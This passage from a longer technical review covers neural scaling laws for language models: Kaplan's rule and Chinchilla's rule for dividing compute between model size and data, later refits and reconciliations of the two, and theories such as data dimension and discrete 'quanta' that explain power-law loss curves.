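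To see whether the trend was peculiar to Reddit links, the researchers tested the models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large general collection of web pages, without training on any of them. The loss on each fell with model size at nearly the same rate as on WebText2, with a roughly constant gap between the two losses. How well a model did on the other texts depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2, and not on its depth or how long it had trained. This makes it less likely that the larger models were only learning patterns specific to one dataset. But all the test collections were ordinary written text, so the researchers could not tell from this experiment how the models would do on something very different.

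Larger models also learned faster. The largest needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest to reach a given loss.

### Caveats and the missing floor

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained the laws. They called the dependence on model size and compute "especially mysterious", and warned that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust the formulas. (Later researchers have proposed several explanations.)

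The researchers also listed limitations of their work. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment of the parameters is, but they might have missed another important setting, such as the scale of the random starting values. They did not experiment with different ways of preventing overfitting. They also did not try higher learning rates in runs that stopped well before the loss levelled off, which might have benefited from them. This matters because they recommend such runs in their advice on dividing compute between model size and data. Their compute estimate leaves out a part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the passage, so it could mislead for models that read very long texts.

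None of the formulas has a term for irreducible loss, although Rosenfeld and colleagues had included one. The omission affects the meaning of the exponent as well as the loss predicted at very large scales. In the last row of the table above, ten times the parameters lower the loss from 2.76 to 2.32 nats. If the irreducible loss were 1.5 nats, the reducible loss would fall from 1.26 to 0.82, giving an exponent of about 0.19 instead of 0.076. Over a limited range, slow progress towards zero and faster progress towards a floor produce similar curves, so the measurements are consistent with either.

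### Images, video and mathematics

Nine months later, Henighan and colleagues fitted laws with a floor to other kinds of data. They trained transformers on images, videos, captioned images and computer-generated mathematics problems, with only small changes to the network. For images and videos, the model predicts pixels or compressed codes one after another, as a language model predicts tokens. For a selection of their data, the fits gave:

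| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token, from model size) | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (GPT-3 results) | none fitted | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

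Some of the difference between language and the rest comes from the formula, since the language fit doesn't subtract a floor. But the exponents also differ among the images, which share a formula and come from one collection. Shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 nearly doubles the exponent. The exponent therefore depends on what the model predicts, as Hestness and colleagues had also found.

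The loss floors for images look trustworthy. Fits against model size and against compute gave almost the same values, and for the smallest images a fit against dataset size also agreed, at 599 nats per image compared with 602. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the floor, so they predicted these tiny images almost perfectly. The law also held for individual images, not just for the average.

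The mathematics results show that a fitted floor on the loss can come from the limits of the network or its training, not only from randomness in the data. Each problem has one correct answer, so a perfect solver would have a loss of zero, but the fits gave floors of 0.28 by model size and 0.14 by compute. Henighan and colleagues suspected that a training setting had distorted the compute fit, and many of the test problems were harder than those in training. On the harder problems, model size helped only by lowering the training loss, and models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well.

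The best network shape also varied with the type of data. Vectors about 100 times as long as the number of layers worked well for language, but the best ratio for images and mathematics was between 5 and 10, which makes the network much deeper and thinner.

### Can a better architecture change the exponent?

An improvement can lower the whole curve or make it steeper. Lowering it without changing the exponent saves the same share of compute at every scale. Raising the exponent saves a larger share as models grow, so a change that looks minor in a small experiment could save a lot of compute in a large one.

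Hestness and colleagues found that changing the architecture or the training method could lower a model's error but did not noticeably change how quickly the error fell with more data. Word-level LSTMs with two or four layers and a rather different recurrent network all had data exponents of about 0.066. For models that predict characters, Adam, a popular rule for adjusting parameters, reduced the error by about 5% compared with a simpler rule, but the exponents were nearly the same, at 0.095 and 0.094. "We have yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent," they wrote. But these models were small by later standards, and none was a transformer.

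Chen, Vegesna and colleagues wrote in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) that this was still the usual view. As an example of a constant gain, they cite findings that Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, saves about 40% of compute across scales. But they argue that architecture can also change the exponent, and that Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs already showed this.

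Chen and colleagues' own method makes a transformer deeper during training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first and finer ones later, so extra layers may be most useful near the end. The model has an opening block of layers, a core and a closing block, and at a set point in training it starts running the core more times. The added passes can have their own parameters or reuse the existing ones. Chen and colleagues also tested a smaller change that adds no depth, in which they rescaled the vectors between blocks and added back the output of the opening block. This addresses a known weakness of deep transformers, in which the vectors grow from layer to layer until the later layers barely alter them.

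They fitted a separate law with a floor to each design and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. At 10^20 operations, a little over one PF-day, the standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the model that grew by adding new parameters. The ratio was 1.36 for growth that reused parameters and 1.25 for the change between blocks. All three ratios increased with scale. Reusing layers without growth did not improve the exponent.

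The researchers then trained a growing model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the largest amount of compute used in the fits. Its loss matched the law's prediction, which is better evidence for the law than the fit alone. At that scale, the growing model had a 1.8 times compute advantage over a standard transformer, and the researchers project 2.7 times at 10^25 operations. In their headline comparison, the model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, a benchmark of language tasks, with roughly 20 times less compute. Most of that gain must come from other differences between the two training runs, since a standard transformer in the same setup would have been only 1.8 times behind.

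The projected rise from 1.8 to 2.7 means the advantage grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. If the designs share the same floor, the exponent is only about 5% larger. A difference this small is hard to measure and sensitive to the estimate of the floor. The confirming run used about 14 PF-days, so the projection to 10^25 operations extrapolates compute by a factor of more than 8,000. Chen and colleagues have a good case that the exponent is not fixed, but the size of the long-run benefit is much less certain.

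They cite similar claims from other work. One earlier study predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, would increasingly outperform ordinary transformers as training budgets grew. A theoretical study found that networks that learn new internal features during training can have better exponents on hard tasks.

Tuning complicates all of these comparisons. A learning rate that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one, and unless researchers adjust it properly, the measured law will be worse than the design allows. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out a separate training recipe for each architecture. They suggest that researchers who studied growing and looping models earlier may have missed the change in exponent because they did not tune each architecture separately.

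## How to divide a compute budget between model size and data

The compute law in the last section assumes the best model size for each budget. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the model's size on a fixed budget halves the amount of text it can be trained on. A small model trains on a lot of text but soon stops improving, while a very large one has learned little by the time the budget runs out. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal. In 2020 OpenAI published a rule for finding this split, and in 2022 DeepMind published a very different one.

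### Kaplan's rule

Kaplan and colleagues started from a formula for the loss partway through training, when text is plentiful:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would eventually reach, given by the parameter law with slightly refitted constants. The second is the extra loss from stopping after S parameter updates. For a model with a billion parameters, the first term is 2.35 nats. Stopping after 10,000 updates adds 0.31 nats, and stopping after 100,000 adds 0.05. The formula fits poorly at the very start of training, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" calls the fits imperfect but compelling for such a simple equation.

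To turn updates into compute, they needed to know how many tokens each update should use. *An earlier OpenAI study*, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), had supplied the idea of a critical batch size, beyond which extra text does little to make each update less noisy. The study predicted the critical size, to within an order of magnitude, from the noise in the updates, across tasks where it ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million. For a given target loss, the number of updates S and the number of tokens E obey

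(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min is the fewest updates that could reach the target and E_min is the fewest tokens. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. A run at that size needs twice the minimum of each. A run with batches ten times as large needs only 1.1 times the minimum updates, but 11 times the minimum tokens, and therefore 11 times the minimum compute.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a critical batch size for language models of 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens, where L is the loss in nats. This gives about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and about 1.1 million at a loss of 3. Better models need larger batches because they have already learned the obvious patterns, so the signal left in each sample is small relative to the noise.

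With compute fixed, a larger model gets fewer updates. Making the model 1% larger lowers the first term of the loss by 0.077%, but it also means 1% fewer updates, which raises the second term by 0.76%. At the best model size these changes cancel, so 0.077 times the first term equals 0.76 times the second, and the second term is about a tenth of the first. (The batch size also depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small change in model size leaves the loss unchanged, so this dependence doesn't affect the result.) A compute-optimal run therefore stops when its loss is about 10% above the level it would eventually reach with more training.

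The growth rate follows from the exponents. To lower the loss by 1% while keeping that 10% gap, a developer needs about 14% more parameters, 5% more tokens per update and 1% more updates, which together take 21% more compute. Most of the new compute goes into the model. In logarithms, the model's share is 0.68 with the rounded exponents given here. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.71, and when they looked directly for the best model at each budget they measured 0.73:

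N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73

C is the compute budget in PF-days, assuming small, efficient batches. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as much compute. Since compute is proportional to model size times tokens, and the optimal model size grows as C^0.73, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text.

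Most researchers at the time trained models until they had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues assumed this typically meant stopping at 2% above the final loss, and calculated that their method would reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" noted a problem with its advice to put most additional compute into a larger model. To avoid overfitting, a dataset has to grow roughly as C^0.54, where C is training compute, but under the paper's rule it grows with an exponent only about half as large. Large enough models would therefore overfit even if they never saw the same text twice. The two trends cross at around 10,000 PF-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and the scaling laws must fail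 by then. The paper described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, announced four months later, used 3,640 PF-days.

### Chinchilla

By 2021 DeepMind, which Gwern had associated with the weak scaling hypothesis, had trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether that was a sensible use of the compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split between model size and data.

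"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) plots loss against compute for models of different sizes, each trained for four different lengths of time. The run with the lowest loss at each level of compute C gives the best model size for that budget. This size grew as C^0.50.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes at each one. For each budget, the final loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, and a fitted parabola gave the size with the lowest loss. That size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

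**A formula.** They fitted all the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite training. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Substituting D = C / 6N and minimising gives a best size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.46.

The dispute is about the exponent in the last expression. If the penalties for a small model and for little text shrink at the same rate, so that α equals β, the exponent is exactly one half, and parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. All three estimates are close to one half. The fixed-budget method gave 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

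Hoffmann and colleagues first compared their rule with Kaplan's at a budget of 10^21 operations. Kaplan's rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They then applied their rule to Gopher's compute budget and estimated that the best model would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

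Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text, and had a lower perplexity on WikiText-103 (7.16 against Gopher's 7.75). On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It also outscored Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, on most of the tests they shared. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it also needed less compute to run.

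Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than how they split compute between model size and data. Chinchilla's training used a newer rule for adjusting parameters, a more precise stored copy of them, and a slightly different mixture of text. In a test with 680 million parameters, the new setup clearly beat Gopher's, so some of the gain came from better training rather than from the split. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include test passages, and Hoffmann and colleagues relied more on tasks like MMLU for that reason. They also had only two runs at this scale, with no model sizes in between. Still, the small-scale experiments and the large run support the same conclusion, and a fourfold difference in model size is hard to explain by details of the optimizer.

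### The refitted formula

The formula method had an error. Its constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper by converting each dot's position and colour into a model size, a compute budget and a loss.

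Their fit was

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

which gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and about 20 tokens per parameter. All three methods then agree.

The original fit had two errors. The software that searched for the best constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made its remaining progress look negligible. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens. The early stop explains why the paper reported an implausibly narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

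The new constants aren't precise either. The constant 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293, although the exponent for model size is much more certain, at 0.51 plus or minus 0.02. The estimated irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats in the refit, which used the same formula and the same kind of data, so this estimate is a poor guide to the true entropy of text.

### GPT-3's budget under each rule

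GPT-3's known training budget of 3,640 PF-days, or about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, can serve as an example. Kaplan's rule uses half of this, 1,820 PF-days, because a run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum compute. It gives 1.3 × 10^9 × 1,820^0.73, or about 310 billion parameters. Dividing the full budget by 6N, where N is the number of parameters, then gives about 170 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the same budget gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

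| Split of 3.14 × 10^23 operations | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from the refitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 310 billion | 170 billion | 0.5 | 2.03 |
| OpenAI's actual choice | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.01 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | 1.99 |

Going from GPT-3's split to 20 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by less than 1%, or about 8% of the loss above the floor. But because loss falls so slowly with compute, the same formula implies that a model with 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute. It would also have been less than a third of the size, which would have made it much cheaper to run.

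These losses are rough and aren't estimates of GPT-3's real loss, because the formula comes from models of at most 16 billion parameters and from DeepMind's text and vocabulary. The first row probably understates the loss under Kaplan's rule. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because some of them had far higher losses than other runs with similar budgets. Kaplan's split is close to that range, at 0.5 tokens per parameter.

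Small departures from the best model size matter little under either rule. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. This is convenient for developers, but it makes the exponent hard to measure, since many sizes have almost the same loss.

### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate schedule. Developers normally raise the learning rate from zero over the first updates (warmup) and lower it towards the end, which helps the model settle. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, with the rate falling over about 131 billion tokens, and measured the loss at points along the way. At 10 billion tokens, a model's learning rate was still high, so its loss was worse than on a schedule designed to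 end there. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but they didn't show that it changes the best split between model size and data.

Two teams found in 2024 that the learning-rate schedule hardly affected the best split between model size and data. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap between the two results to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a significant share of the parameters only in small models.

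A simplified version of the argument shows how an exponent near 0.73 can arise. It assumes that all models have the same shape, so the number of layers grows in proportion to the vector length d. The embedding parameters then grow as d and all other parameters as d³. In tiny models most parameters are embeddings, so the total parameter count grows roughly as d. If the correct rule is that tokens should grow in proportion to total parameters, tokens also grow as d. A researcher who leaves out the embeddings sees parameters growing as d³ and compute C growing as d³ × d, or d⁴, so the parameter count appears to grow as C^(3/4). With the embeddings included, compute grows as d² and the parameter count grows as C^(1/2).

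Pearce and Song did the full calculation by using the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models. The models ranged from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, which is about the range in the 2020 paper. The best size grew as C^0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and as C^0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The simulation is stronger evidence than these runs because the trained models were tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time.

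Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the more laborious route of rebuilding the 2020 experiment and correcting one thing at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. Before their adjustment for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.88, and that is the figure to compare with the top row here:

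| Setup (each row keeps the changes above it, except where noted) | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 paper | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning rate's decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
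| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute of the embeddings and of the final layer, which produces the token probabilities. This caused an error of about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Pearce and Song's explanation overlaps with this one.

A separate problem came from the warmup, in which Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 updates, about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. For small models, the best stopping point fell inside or just after the warmup, and they had to train on far more text than they should have needed to get past it. As budgets grew, models already had enough tokens to get past the warmup, so nearly all the extra compute went into model size and the exponent for model size came out too high. Porian and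 colleagues instead used one token of warmup per parameter.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought important, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. It also lowered the loss, more so at larger scales, so it is good practice even though it has little effect on how to split the budget. Tuning the batch size and learning rate individually closed the rest of the gap. The 2020 batches of 524,288 tokens were so large that the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues had tried to correct for this afterwards using their critical batch size, and the correction lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues cast some doubt on the idea of a critical size, below which all batches should do equally well, because they found a best size below which results got worse. They thought this might disappear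 with more tuning.

I find the explanation from these two papers convincing, mainly because the experiments reproduce the wrong answer as well as the right one.

The errors are largest in small models and shrink as models grow, so Kaplan's rule extended quirks of models with a few million parameters to models with hundreds of billions. The earlier OpenAI study of images and video by Henighan and colleagues found a similar exponent, which seemed to support the rule. Porian and colleagues point out that this study also left out the final layer and used a long warmup, so it was not an independent check. Their own runs were much smaller than DeepMind's, but their final fit, extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

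The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less settled than the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study that found a lower ratio was best on higher-quality text, and Porian and colleagues cite another that found a higher one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results under various changes and concluded that the guidance is robust.

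### Fits that fail away from their own ratio

Once 20 tokens per parameter became a standard, some researchers began fitting scaling laws to test models that were all trained at that ratio or another fixed one. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this is risky. At a fixed ratio, the model-size penalty and the data penalty always shrink together, so the fit cannot separate their effects.

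Suppose both exponents are 0.35. At 20 tokens per parameter, a law with A = 1,000 and B = 0, in which only model size matters, gives the same loss as a law with A = 0 and B = 2,850, in which only the amount of text matters. No number of training runs at that ratio can distinguish the two laws. At one token per parameter, however, the second law predicts almost three times as much loss above the floor as the first. Real exponents differ slightly, so runs at a single ratio can separate the two terms in principle, but the difference is so small that the constants remain very uncertain.

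Kricheli and colleagues derived a test, usable before any training, for whether a planned set of ratios is varied enough. They applied it to 24 published sets of experiments, and 13 failed. Most failed by less than a factor of four, which they describe as a weakly determined split rather than a useless fit. The Chinchilla experiments, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably. Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models on five collections of text. In 97.3% of comparisons, sets of runs that were not tied to fixed ratios predicted new models better than a set that used the same 12 ratios at every size. The largest of these models had only 77 million parameters, so the mathematical argument is stronger evidence here than the win rate.

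Developers often depart from the compute-optimal ratio on purpose, because it minimises only training compute. A company that expects to run a model many times may prefer a smaller one trained on more tokens, which takes more compute to train but less to run. To choose well, it needs a scaling law that remains accurate at 100 or 200 tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla formula itself may also need revision. In it, the benefit of more text does not depend on model size, whereas in the formula Kaplan and colleagues used for limited data, it does. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two ideas. On one large grid of training runs, its formula had about half the error of Chinchilla's within the fitted range, but nearly the same error at the furthest extrapolation.

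### What this did to the scaling hypothesis

The correction changed how to divide compute between model size and data, but loss still falls predictably with compute. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor fitted their well-tuned runs and accurately predicted the loss of a larger model with 901 million parameters. The exponent in that fit was about 0.1, twice the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, partly because the earlier law had no floor. Pearce and Song give 0.178 for the Chinchilla formula. Loss therefore approaches the floor faster than the 2020 exponent suggested, though the floor limits how far it can fall.

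The argument that scaling was affordable had to change more, because people had been measuring progress in parameters. Under Kaplan's rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, five times GPT-3's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.27 × 10^26, about 400 times GPT-3's compute. At Gwern's estimate of $5 million for GPT-3, and with no fall in prices, training would cost about $25 million under Kaplan's rule and $2 billion under Hoffmann's. Gwern's expectation that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million fits only the older rule. The newer split still reaches a given loss with less compute and a smaller model. But one cannot judge a model well by its parameter count without also knowing how much text it was trained on.

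The biggest change was in the amount of text needed for training. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for about 3.5 times as many tokens under Kaplan's rule and ten times as many under Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia more than three times, and a trillion-parameter model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens.

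## Explanations of why loss falls as a power law

Estimates such as 20 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model come from extending a fitted curve far past the runs that produced it. A good fit doesn't justify this on its own, as Kaplan's rule for splitting compute showed. A theory that tied the exponent to some property of text or of networks would help, because researchers could check whether that property persists at larger scales. They have proposed several such properties since 2020.

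### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) tied the exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which the examples vary. A photograph of a face may have a million pixel values, but far fewer numbers, for pose, lighting and the shape of the features, would describe most of the variation. Face photographs therefore lie near a low-dimensional surface, called a manifold, within the space of all pixel values.

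A simplified calculation shows how this can produce a power law. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function on a d-dimensional surface by dividing the surface into patches and fitting a flat piece to each one. If the number of patches grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows as the square of the width, and the squared error as the fourth power, so

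L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

where E is again the irreducible loss. In 10 dimensions, ten times the parameters remove 60% of the loss above the floor, but in 50 dimensions they remove only 17%. By this formula, the model-size exponent of 0.348 in the refitted Chinchilla law implies about 11 dimensions, and the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted without a floor implies about 53. The inferred dimension of language thus depends heavily on how one treats the irreducible loss.

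The account loosely matches the results for images. Smaller images have fewer ways to vary, and they had the larger exponents in Henighan and colleagues' fits. It is harder to apply to language because text is a sequence of discrete tokens with no obvious manifold, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

Bahri and colleagues (2021) distinguished two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, the error comes from chance fluctuations in a finite sample. This happens, for example, in a program that estimates the next token by counting how often each token has followed another. Barkeshli and colleagues derive its expected loss as E + B/D, where B is a constant and D is the number of tokens, so the exponent is 1. In the resolution-limited regime, there are too few examples or parameters to capture the fine detail of the surface, and the exponent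 depends on the dimension. Language models have data exponents well below 1, so on this account they are in the resolution-limited regime.

### Rare items and discrete pieces

Hutter (2021) explained the learning curve by how often items occur instead of by geometry. His learner is a table, not a neural network, and can answer only about items it has already seen. In text, a few items are very common and a great many are rare, a pattern called Zipf's law. If the kth most common item has a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then after D examples the learner has seen roughly the D^(1/(1+α)) most common items. The error is the total probability of the rest, which falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The error falls more slowly when rare items hold more of the probability. Because the learner has no network, this explanation does not predict how loss changes with model size.

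In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to networks. They suppose that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) condenses their model into three hypotheses: networks learn discrete computations that reduce the loss, they learn the most useful ones first, and how often predictions use each one falls as a power law of its rank.

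The power law for the loss follows in a few steps. Assume, for simplicity, that each prediction needs exactly one piece, and that lacking it always costs the same extra loss Δ. Let the piece of rank k have frequency c/k^(1+α), where c makes the frequencies add up to 1. A network that has learned the first n pieces pays the extra loss only on predictions that need a later one:

L(n) = E + Δ × Σ c/k^(1+α), summed over all k greater than n

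For large n, the sum is close to c/(α × n^α), so the loss above the floor falls as n^(−α). If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and therefore

L − E ∝ N^(−α)

For data, suppose a network learns a piece after it appears a fixed number of times in training. The rarest piece it can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The table-keeping model gives the same exponent.

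The table below gives the share of the removable loss that remains after a network has learned a given number of pieces. An α of 0.35 is close to the model-size exponent in the refitted Chinchilla law.

| Pieces learned | Loss remaining, α = 1 | Loss remaining, α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0061% | 3.3% |

The loss drops abruptly each time the network learns a piece, but the later drops are tiny. With α at 0.35, learning the 10th piece removes 1.3% of the original removable loss and learning the 1,000th removes 0.0026%. The average loss therefore looks smooth, but a test on only the task that needs the 1,000th piece would show the network failing and then succeeding. Michaud and colleagues offer this as an explanation of sudden jumps in task scores.

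### How the discrete-pieces model has fared

Michaud and colleagues first checked their prediction on artificial data. In one set of puzzles, a network had to determine whether certain bits in a string included an odd number of ones, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. Cagnetta and colleagues list later proofs of the same idea for this puzzle and two other simple systems. Because the researchers built the pieces into the data, these results show that the mechanism can produce a power law, but not that language contains such pieces. For real language models, Michaud and colleagues used gradients, the corrections each prediction would make to the parameters, to sort a model's behaviour into candidate pieces.

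The model predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size, which researchers can check without identifying any pieces. If α is 0.35, the data exponent should be about 0.26, but the refitted Chinchilla law has exponents of 0.366 for data and 0.348 for model size. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text and found an even larger gap in the wrong direction, with average exponents of 0.51 for data and 0.35 for model size.

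The model's assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency may be wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) observes that this holds only under plain stochastic gradient descent, where each correction is proportional to the gradient. Developers normally use rules such as Adam, which rescale the corrections. If a network instead learns pieces at a steady rate, the number learned grows in proportion to training steps, and the exponent for steps equals the one for model size. That would be close to the Chinchilla result, in which each model read its text once, so more data also meant more steps.

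A fairer test holds the text fixed and trains on it repeatedly, so that data really is the limit. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, did this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens. They tuned every combination separately. In their runs, the benefit of extra text grew with model size, which the Chinchilla formula can't reproduce but the discrete-pieces model can. Its law for both resources is

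L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of unique tokens and A and B are constants. The form resembles the one that Kaplan and colleagues chose in 2020 for limited data, with a floor added.

Xu and colleagues fitted each formula to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses on the largest. The typical error was 0.031 nats for Chinchilla's formula and 0.015 for the quanta law, which has one constant fewer. SoftQ, a modified law with an extra constant that sets how sharply the limit shifts from model size to data, had an error of 0.006. The ranking was the same on another team's data. These results support the idea that model size and data jointly limit how much a network can learn, though SoftQ's extra constant came from the fit and not from the theory. The test also extrapolated only from 300 to 400 million tokens.

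Another objection is that the model treats the pieces as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When* (2026) criticizes it for leaving out how some skills build on others. A network can hardly learn to add long numbers before it can read digits, however often long sums appear. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys other accounts of the order in which pieces are learned, including "domino" effects, which can arise when tasks differ in frequency or build on one another. If dependencies matter much, frequency alone won't determine when a piece is learned, and the sum above becomes an approximation of unknown accuracy.

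Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the manifold and the discrete pieces as two aspects of one theory, but Brill still planned to test the predictions on more realistic toy models.

### Stepwise learning of individual tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps directly in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set throughout training. Each token here is one occurrence in context, so the same word in two sentences counts twice. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted an S-shaped function to each of these curves and called its midpoint the token's learning time. The loss on some tokens rose instead, as if the model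 had forgotten them.

The same tokens dropped at about the same time in runs with different random starting points, so the timing comes mainly from the text and not from chance. After the researchers lined the drops up by learning time, their average shapes were nearly identical, whether the text was code, mathematics or ordinary web pages. What differed was when they happened. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had late ones, roughly as a power law. If p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ and g is the average shape of a drop, the loss falls at time t at the rate

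−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) × g(t − τ) dτ

This closely reproduced the measured rate. It also worked when the researchers replaced training time with the amount of data (50 runs of 1 to 35 billion tokens) or model size (60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters).

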